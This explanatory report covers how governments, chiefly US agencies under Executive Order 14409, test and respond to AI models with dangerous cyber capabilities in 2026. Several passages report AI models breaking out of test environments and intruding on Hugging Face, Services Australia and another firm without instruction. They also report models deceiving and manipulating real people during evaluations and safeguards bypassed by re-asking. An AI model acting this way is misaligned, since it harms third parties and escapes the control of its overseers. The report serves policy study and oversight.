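# Which authorities act first when an AI model shows a dangerous cyber capability

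## Dangerous cyber thresholds and the ways a government can respond

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Companies build these models to write, reason and program, and a model that programs well can also find flaws in other people's programs and work out how to exploit them. In 2026 several models became so good at this that governments began to treat the skill as a national-security problem. The available laws dealt mostly with other matters, such as exports, bank safety and computer crime, and different agencies held the powers. Which authority can act first therefore depends a good deal on what has happened and who holds the model.

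### What counts as a dangerous capability

A cyberattack takes several skills, and a model can have one without the rest. An attack starts with finding a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the makers never intended. A flaw the makers do not yet know about is called a "zero-day".

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a flaw in FFmpeg, a software library that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg's decoder keeps a table of which "slice" of a video frame each block of the picture belongs to, and the number 65,535 in that table means "no slice". Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536, which creates a real slice with that number. The decoder then treats an empty position as a neighbouring block and writes data outside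 its own memory. The flaw was in the code for 16 years, and automated testing tools ran the faulty line five million times without catching it.

To attack a system through a known flaw, someone has to write an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the flaw to crash the machine or run the attacker's own code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate capabilities and notes that an attacker needs both. For example, Carlini and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

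The big jump came in exploit writing. Anthropic gave its models a set of already repaired flaws in the Firefox browser and asked them to write exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, until then its best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test. These are Anthropic's own figures, but Epoch AI collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

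The remaining skill is taking an intrusion from a first foothold to control of a whole network, through dozens of steps, without a person directing each one. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test this skill. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

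The simulation behind that result starts with the attacker already inside the network, and it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The test therefore supports the claim that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. That widens the pool of possible attackers well beyond specialists. Anthropic had not set out to train these skills, which came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. A government may therefore not foresee a dangerous capability from reading a developer's plans, so somebody has to test the model.

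### Thresholds and incidents

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of measured ability, here in cyberattack, at which a developer or government has said extra precautions are needed. An incident is an actual break-in, theft or disruption, usually with a victim.

Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a threshold case because the worry came from test results, while the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was an incident. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts that an AI model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its developer's test environment, and broke into another company's working systems. An incident can also come before a threshold case. In autumn 2025, months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely.

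The difference matters because much existing law applies only after an incident. Police can investigate a break-in, and a victim can report one. A high test score has no victim and breaks no computer-crime law, so a government that wants to act on it needs another legal basis.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. AISI gave each model a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) for every attempt at its simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A tester with less money could have rated the same model lower. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can now make this decision official under Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, by designating a model with advanced cyber capabilities as a "covered frontier model".

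### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available and instead gave access to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. The field calls these organisations trusted partners, meaning that they may use a restricted model before the public does, or instead of the public. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

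The idea was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but the software's makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had human specialists check the most severe reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming volunteer maintainers. By September, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

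Anthropic presented all of this as its own choice. It mentioned "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do, but no order from them. So the company imposed the first restriction in the case that made the question urgent, and a government could not count on the next developer to do the same.

### Four things a government can do

The options come down to learning of the capability, restricting the model, protecting the systems at risk, and warning other governments.

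Learning that a model has a dangerous capability is logically the first step, though other steps sometimes precede it. A government can test the model itself, rely on the developer's disclosures, or learn of the capability from a break-in. It may have little time to find out. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it available for download by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July. They found K3's cyber capabilities well below those of the best American models, though it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

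Restricting the model means limiting who can use it or what it will do for them. This is the step that most needs legal force when a developer is unwilling. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict two later Anthropic models.

Protecting the targets means finding flaws in their software, writing repairs (patches) and getting people to install them. This helps against every attacker, whichever model they use, but it is slow because each organisation has to know what software it runs, test the patch and then apply it. In *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told clients to expect more critical flaws and more patches as a result of Glasswing, and to expect attackers to exploit some flaws before any patch existed.

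A government can extend the protection abroad by warning others. Banks, hospitals and power companies in many countries run the same operating systems, and a government that learns of a danger early may be the only one that knows. It can issue a warning without waiting for the other three steps, but details that help defenders find a flaw can also help attackers.

Restriction and protection depend on each other. Withholding a model gives defenders time to repair vulnerabilities, but it helps only if they use that time.

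### Who has power, and of what kind

A body can know about a danger, or be officially in charge of responding to it, and still lack the power to order anyone to act.

Legal authority is the power under law to order, forbid or require something. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, has this authority. It can send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. But a different part of the department, CAISI, runs the government's model tests.

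AISI tested Mythos Preview and published the results, but it has no power to stop a release. Its report ended with advice to install security updates and control access.

A lead agency coordinates a response, whether or not it can compel anyone. The US National Cyber Director, a White House post, has a mostly coordinating role. The director brings departments together on cyber policy but cannot order a private developer to withdraw a model. It can also be unclear which agency leads. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) urged the US government to decide, before an AI emergency, which department would do what. Two years later, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* made the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly responsible for setting the cyber threshold, in consultation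 with several other offices.

Informal influence is the ability to get things done by asking. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large US banks to discuss it, though neither official regulates AI developers. The law firm HSF Kramer cites press reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. No licensing rule required OpenAI to agree. Such a request can work within a day, and it probably works better when the company knows that the government could use a binding power next.

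| Body | What it does in a case like this |
|---|---|
| BIS (US) | Administers export controls; can require a licence from a single company by letter |
| CAISI (US) | Tests models for the Commerce Department |
| NSA (US) | Signals-intelligence agency; its director designates covered frontier models |
| CISA (US) | Helps federal agencies and infrastructure operators fix flaws and handle break-ins |
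| National Cyber Director (US) | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House |
| FBI (US) | Investigates computer crime |
| Treasury and Federal Reserve (US) | Watch over banks and the financial system |
| AISI (UK) | Tests advanced models for the government |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Advises organisations on defence and handles serious incidents |
| AI Office (EU) | Supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act |
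| Australian Signals Directorate | Combines signals intelligence with national cyber defence |

### Hosted models and released weights

The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model without the developer.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send requests and receive answers. The developer can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban customers, improve the safeguards after release or shut the model down. Glasswing partners reached Mythos Preview this way, through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so access could be cut off at a few points. The June 2026 export-control order also had force because Anthropic could disable the affected models worldwide.

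An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that release permanently removes the options of monitoring, controlling access and withdrawing the model. People can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines. A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but a user with the weights can often undo that training easily.

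GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, made this a practical problem. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. After the release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that finding, but AISI had also met little resistance from earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a request, AISI got past the refusal by asking again.

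Open weights are useful in defence. An organisation can run the model privately, without sending its code to anyone, and nobody can take the model away. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to help defend itself during the July intrusion, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But releasing the weights nearly eliminates one of a government's four options, an order to the developer. Such an order can stop future versions and perhaps take down an official download page, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The government is left with protecting the targets and warning others.

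Theft of the weights has much the same effect, though fewer people may hold copies. Wasil and colleagues warned in 2024 that a leak or theft could seriously weaken a government's ability to respond.

The gap between the best hosted models and the best open-weight ones matters because it is roughly the time defenders have. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later put GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's combined index. The two estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened again. Restricting a hosted model therefore gives defenders about half a year before a comparable model may be free to download.

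### Questions to ask of any power

Agencies have many powers that might apply to a dangerous model, but most are weaker in a particular case than they look in outline. Six questions help to sort these powers.

- What triggers it? Some powers need a break-in, others an export or a contract with the government. Few start from a test result. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which does nothing about a model that merely could.
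- Who signs? An official can send a letter the same afternoon. A measure that needs the president or several departments to agree will usually take longer.
- How fast does it take effect? Mythos Preview could produce an exploit overnight, and Moonshot left eleven days between launching Kimi K3 and the planned release of its weights. A rule that takes months to write would miss both.
- Whom does it bind? It might be the developer, the cloud company that hosts the model, the user, or the owner of the vulnerable system. A US order to a US company does not bind a laboratory in Beijing.
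- How long does it last? Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. A restriction that lapses after a few weeks may end while many of the flaws are still open.
- Who can review it? That could be a court, a legislature or only the agency that issued the order. It also matters whether customers who lose access can bring a challenge, or only the developer, and whether anyone can get a ruling while the order is still in force.

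## Testing models and deciding that one has crossed the threshold

Before a model has harmed anyone, the best evidence that it is dangerous comes from testing it, and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. Testing is easy after release, because anyone with an account can try a hosted model and anyone with enough computers can run an open-weight one, but by then attackers can use the model too.

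The US government tests models through voluntary agreements with their developers. CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate their models before and after release. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the May arrangement also included a task force through which officials from other agencies could test models, including in classified settings.

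However, CAISI had no official threshold. Four weeks later, President Trump signed an order to set one and gave the decision to the NSA.

### Section 3 of the executive order

Trump nearly signed a stricter version of Executive Order 14409. In May the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, which the order Trump signed on 2 June cut to 30. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Sacks dropped his opposition after the change.

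Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking models' cyberattack capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

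The NSA director then makes the designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and others from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name). NIST has a say in designing the benchmark but is not listed among those consulted on the designation. The order gives the director "such a determination" just after mentioning the threshold, so the phrase could mean choosing the threshold, applying it to a model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both.

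Tillipman points out that the director does not have to wait for a developer to ask. But the NSA can't measure an unreleased model without access to it, and developers give that access voluntarily. A developer may let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners".

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) shows that the order's 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often call this a 30-day review before public release. The order sets no date for public release. It also doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' early access may last, so a model could in principle stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely. The developer and the government choose those companies together, whereas Anthropic had presented the partner list for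 Project Glasswing as its own.

The last clause of Section 3 rules out any reading that would authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. A later general clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The order itself therefore gives no remedy to a company that thinks the NSA has wrongly designated its model.

The designation is unusual among government powers because it can start from a test result alone and needs only one official's decision. But it does not require the developer to do anything. According to the Brennan Center, the developer can apparently release the model after 30 days even if the testers have not finished or disagree with the company about how to fix a problem.

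According to the same analysis, the agencies probably don't have the people for the job. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under this administration. The NSA avoided deep staff cuts but lost much of its leadership in 2025.

A second document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, followed on 5 June. According to *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), the memorandum is about speeding up the government's own use of AI for national security. The testing roles seem to come from the order alone.

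### The August framework

The order left the practical terms to a "voluntary framework" that officials would design with AI developers. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final text with a group of invited companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it.

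The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either of the last two terms. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to launch rather than early versions. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

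The framework would also limit employees' access to the model during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework covers a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier governance proposals did not cover. But a company that submits only a nearly finished model may already have used earlier versions internally for some time.

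The framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. The order refers to "AI models" without distinguishing open from closed, so the officials who wrote the framework chose to exclude them. The exclusion makes some sense because a Chinese laboratory would probably not volunteer for an American review, and secure storage achieves little for files that anyone will soon be able to download. But it also leaves out an American company about to release a dangerous open-weight model, and that kind of release is the hardest to reverse. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would start to prefer closed models that looked government-approved.

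Little more became public during the autumn. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews. CBS News (2026) found the text still unpublished on 10 September, and on 9 October the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for public criteria for trusted partners.

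On 4 October, Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose work would include outreach to AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

### CAISI after the order

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. CAISI would keep testing models internally. Some people in the administration complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

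Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, criticized the halt. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

In July, six weeks after the reported halt, CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI. CAISI has also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, that put its cyber skills level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These reports do not show that CAISI is free to publish on new American models. The public may end up with official test results only for models the US government cannot restrict.

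Tillipman thinks moving the decision to the NSA was a mistake. CAISI already had the agreements and the experience, and a standards agency can publish a method that companies and courts can examine. Under Tillipman's proposal, the NSA would supply classified information about threats in a confidential annex. The counterargument is that cyberattack is the NSA's field, and few others know what foreign attackers can already do.

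The Federation of American Scientists proposes leaving the final decision with the government but adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. At present nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch the NSA's errors, because the agency applies a standard it helped to set. Outside assessment would add time to a review that has only 30 days, but this seems worthwhile for borderline models, where a second opinion is most useful.

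### What the tests measure and what they miss

The NSA's benchmark is secret, but AISI's published tests suggest what it might contain. Some are "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Each task tests a specific skill in isolation, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step.

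| Model | Range | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |

No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The two versions of Mythos Preview were checkpoints, copies of one model saved at different points in its development, and AISI concludes that capability can jump without a new release. This is a reason to test models close to launch, as the August framework reportedly does. It also means a finding can go out of date if the company keeps improving the model after testing.

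GPT-5.5's score makes it harder to set a threshold. OpenAI had released the model to the public, yet it did as well on The Last Ones as the first version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding. Epoch AI notes that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos have pointed to similar ties on other cyber benchmarks. Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in writing exploits. A threshold based on network takeovers might therefore have covered both models or neither, while one based on writing exploits might have separated them.

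The Kimi K3 results also show how a single score could hide the difference between a model that can move through a weak network and one that can exploit well-built software. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and once took over the whole network. But ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that in a separate test of exploit writing, K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on any of 41 targets. The leading American models succeeded on 20.

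AISI's ranges have no defenders, and they are also getting too easy. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have saturated AISI's tests and broken so sharply from the earlier trend that forecasts have become unreliable. A test that all the top models pass can still show that they crossed an old threshold, but it can't rank them or show how far they are past that threshold.

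Capability tests also leave out much of what determines the danger to the public. When AISI evaluated two newer models in July, it switched off key cyber safeguards to see what the models could do without them. That is the right way to measure capability, but the risk from a hosted model depends on whether its safeguards hold against thousands of users trying to get round them. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. With Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the trouble in June apparently started when another company reported a gap in the safeguards after release, which a capability score would not have revealed.

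Testing carries its own risks. Nolan reports that during those July evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate maintainers of real software, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access. It says the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, and it is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

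In a worse case at Meta, a contractor's misconfigured test accidentally gave the Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access, and the model broke into another company's service and made changes there. Government testing before release can therefore cause harm itself. The secure environments in the August framework may matter as much for preventing such incidents as for protecting trade secrets.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

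The government influenced one major launch before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available at launch. It showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and they asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed, launched a limited preview on 26 June, and told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it and said the company was working with the government to make the models generally available as fast as it could.

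On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement and the Axios report, and treats the episode as the start of government approval for public releases.

The release followed much of the pattern in section 3. The government saw the model early, and the first stage was limited to partners it knew about. The reported clearance came 12 days after the limited preview. But the framework was about five weeks from completion when the preview began, so officials changed the launch through a request rather than by applying agreed rules.

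### Whether this is licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 launch, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the administration's plans will be more burdensome than its predecessor's, also calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime.

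The think tank mainly fears favouritism. With no public rules, a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, or give early access to one political party but not the other. The think tank doesn't claim that either has happened. It also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

The Anthropic order gives this argument only limited support, because it came after a public release, apparently concerned a gap in the safeguards, and was issued when there was no finished framework for Anthropic to refuse. It shows that the government can hurt a developer, but not that it punishes developers for skipping a review. Companies may still conclude that it does. The Brennan Center notes that they know they could face legal and financial trouble if they release a model without the government's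 approval.

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the order's text rules out a licensing requirement. Just Security also argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system on its own, because the order relies on no statute that would allow one, and that courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. A developer that refused would have a strong case against any penalty based on section 3 alone.

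The large developers have also welcomed the order. Altman said it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. OpenAI has even said it will press for mandatory evaluations. Tillipman gives self-interested reasons for this support. Companies that take part help write the terms, and a voluntary system is their best argument against a compulsory one. They also want to sell to the government, whose buyers can favour companies that have gone through the process even if no law requires it. So the companies did consent, but they could not easily risk annoying the government, which is both a customer and a regulator.

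There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. If the government published its test questions, attack methods and scoring rules, developers could train models to do well or badly on the tests. Tillipman, a critic of the system, agrees that confidential testing is defensible. There is also some reason to hide the exact threshold, because a company could otherwise aim to score just below it. But these reasons do not apply to the rules on who may become a trusted partner, how long restricted access can last, or how a developer can contest a designation. The White House could publish those rules and keep the benchmark secret.

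OpenAI waited for clearance for GPT-5.6 although no rule required it to, so on the evidence so far, "licensing" is a fairly good description of what happened but a poor description of the law. A clearer test would be a developer that declined the review, released a capable closed model anyway, and either faced no retaliation or challenged it in court.

Some in Congress would rather not wait for that. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to put oversight of frontier models in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give the president explicit power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. That would give the government more formal authority than it has under section 3 and let developers challenge the use of that authority.

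## Reporting, investigation and command when the first sign is a break-in

Governments sometimes learn of a dangerous capability from a break-in rather than a test. In June and July 2026, models that OpenAI was training or testing broke into two other organisations' computers, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The June break-in was at Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The July break-in was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

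After a break-in, officials have a victim and a possible crime to investigate, but they can act only after someone reports it. The model's developer usually holds most of the evidence.

### Who has to report, and how quickly

Some laws require the AI developer to report, and others require the organisation that was attacked to do so. The table gives the main rules as of early December 2026. "Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's label for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act.

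| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, to the state Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as California's | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
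| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Yes, since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed its safety chapter, to the same bodies | A serious incident, by type | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
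| CIRCIA (US) | Critical-infrastructure operators, to CISA | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonably believing an incident occurred; 24 hours from paying a ransom | Only once CISA's final rule takes effect |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 (US) | Frontier developers, to the federal government | Dangerous capabilities, on one account | None yet | No, a bill |
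| Super Intelligence Force (US) | AI developers, to federal officials | Incidents involving their models | "Immediately" | A demand without legal force |

The status of CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, is the least certain. Congress left the details to CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule and moved the date to May 2026. It is unclear whether CISA met the new date, so the 72-hour reporting requirement may not be in effect yet.

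California's law is in force, but it requires developers to report only a narrow set of "critical safety incidents". These include a theft of model weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic" risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model that breaks into a company and copies some files would not normally qualify. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer whose model escaped from a test could find several reasons in that wording not to report.

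The EU code fits better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt. However, the AI Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model that is not yet on the market. It is therefore debatable whether a European deadline applies when an internal research model causes the damage, as happened at Hugging Face.

The proposed federal act might close part of this gap. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill, introduced on 25 June, that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. This appears to be H.R. 9477. If so, a company would have to tell the government about a capability before it caused an incident. The bill's prospects are poor for now. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees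 approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September. One of those bills would also require incident reports and outside audits.

All of these reporting deadlines run from when somebody discovers or recognises an incident, so shortening them does not help with a break-in that the developer has not noticed.

### Command under Presidential Policy Directive 41

When US officials learn of a serious cyber incident, they are supposed to follow Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016. The directive applies in full to a "significant" incident, one likely to demonstrably harm national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

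The directive divides the work so that agencies don't have to negotiate their roles in the middle of a crisis:

- The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads the threat response. It investigates, collects evidence, identifies the attacker and looks for ways to stop the attack.
- The Department of Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, leads the asset response. It helps the victim repair its systems and looks for other organisations with the same weakness.
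- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which means pulling together what the spy agencies know about the attacker.

A private victim stays in charge of its own operations. Federal agencies coordinate their response through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can include the affected companies. National Security Council officials can order the group to be formed, or at least two of the agencies involved can request it. In December 2020, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a group only three days after the SolarWinds espionage campaign became public.

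The directive makes these bodies lead agencies but gives them no new legal authority. The FBI still needs a warrant or a subpoena to obtain records that a company won't hand over, and CISA generally helps a private victim only when invited. None of them can use the directive to make a developer switch off a model. A bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

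The division of labour also works badly for an accidental attack by an AI model, because the directive treats the attacker and the victim as separate parties. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was the source, the main witness and also a victim, because its models had attacked its own research systems too. The FBI would want to treat such a company as a possible suspect, while CISA would want its engineers' help the same day. The company's lawyers may be reluctant to let the engineers talk freely to CISA if the FBI might question them next.

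No public order has revoked the directive, so it apparently still stands, but the bodies it depends on have changed. CISA has lost staff, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the intelligence director, announced plans to fold the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which the directive names for intelligence support, into other offices. In June 2026, however, a presidential memorandum directed the FBI and the intelligence director's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). An official who already has a contact at the company can find out what happened by phone, which may matter more in the first few hours than how the agencies are formally organised.

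### What the Super Intelligence Force changes

On 29 September the White House released an executive order on "super intelligence" and an agreement with AI companies, and the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with the industry to regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Five days later President Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, but did not say what powers it would have (The News International, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*).

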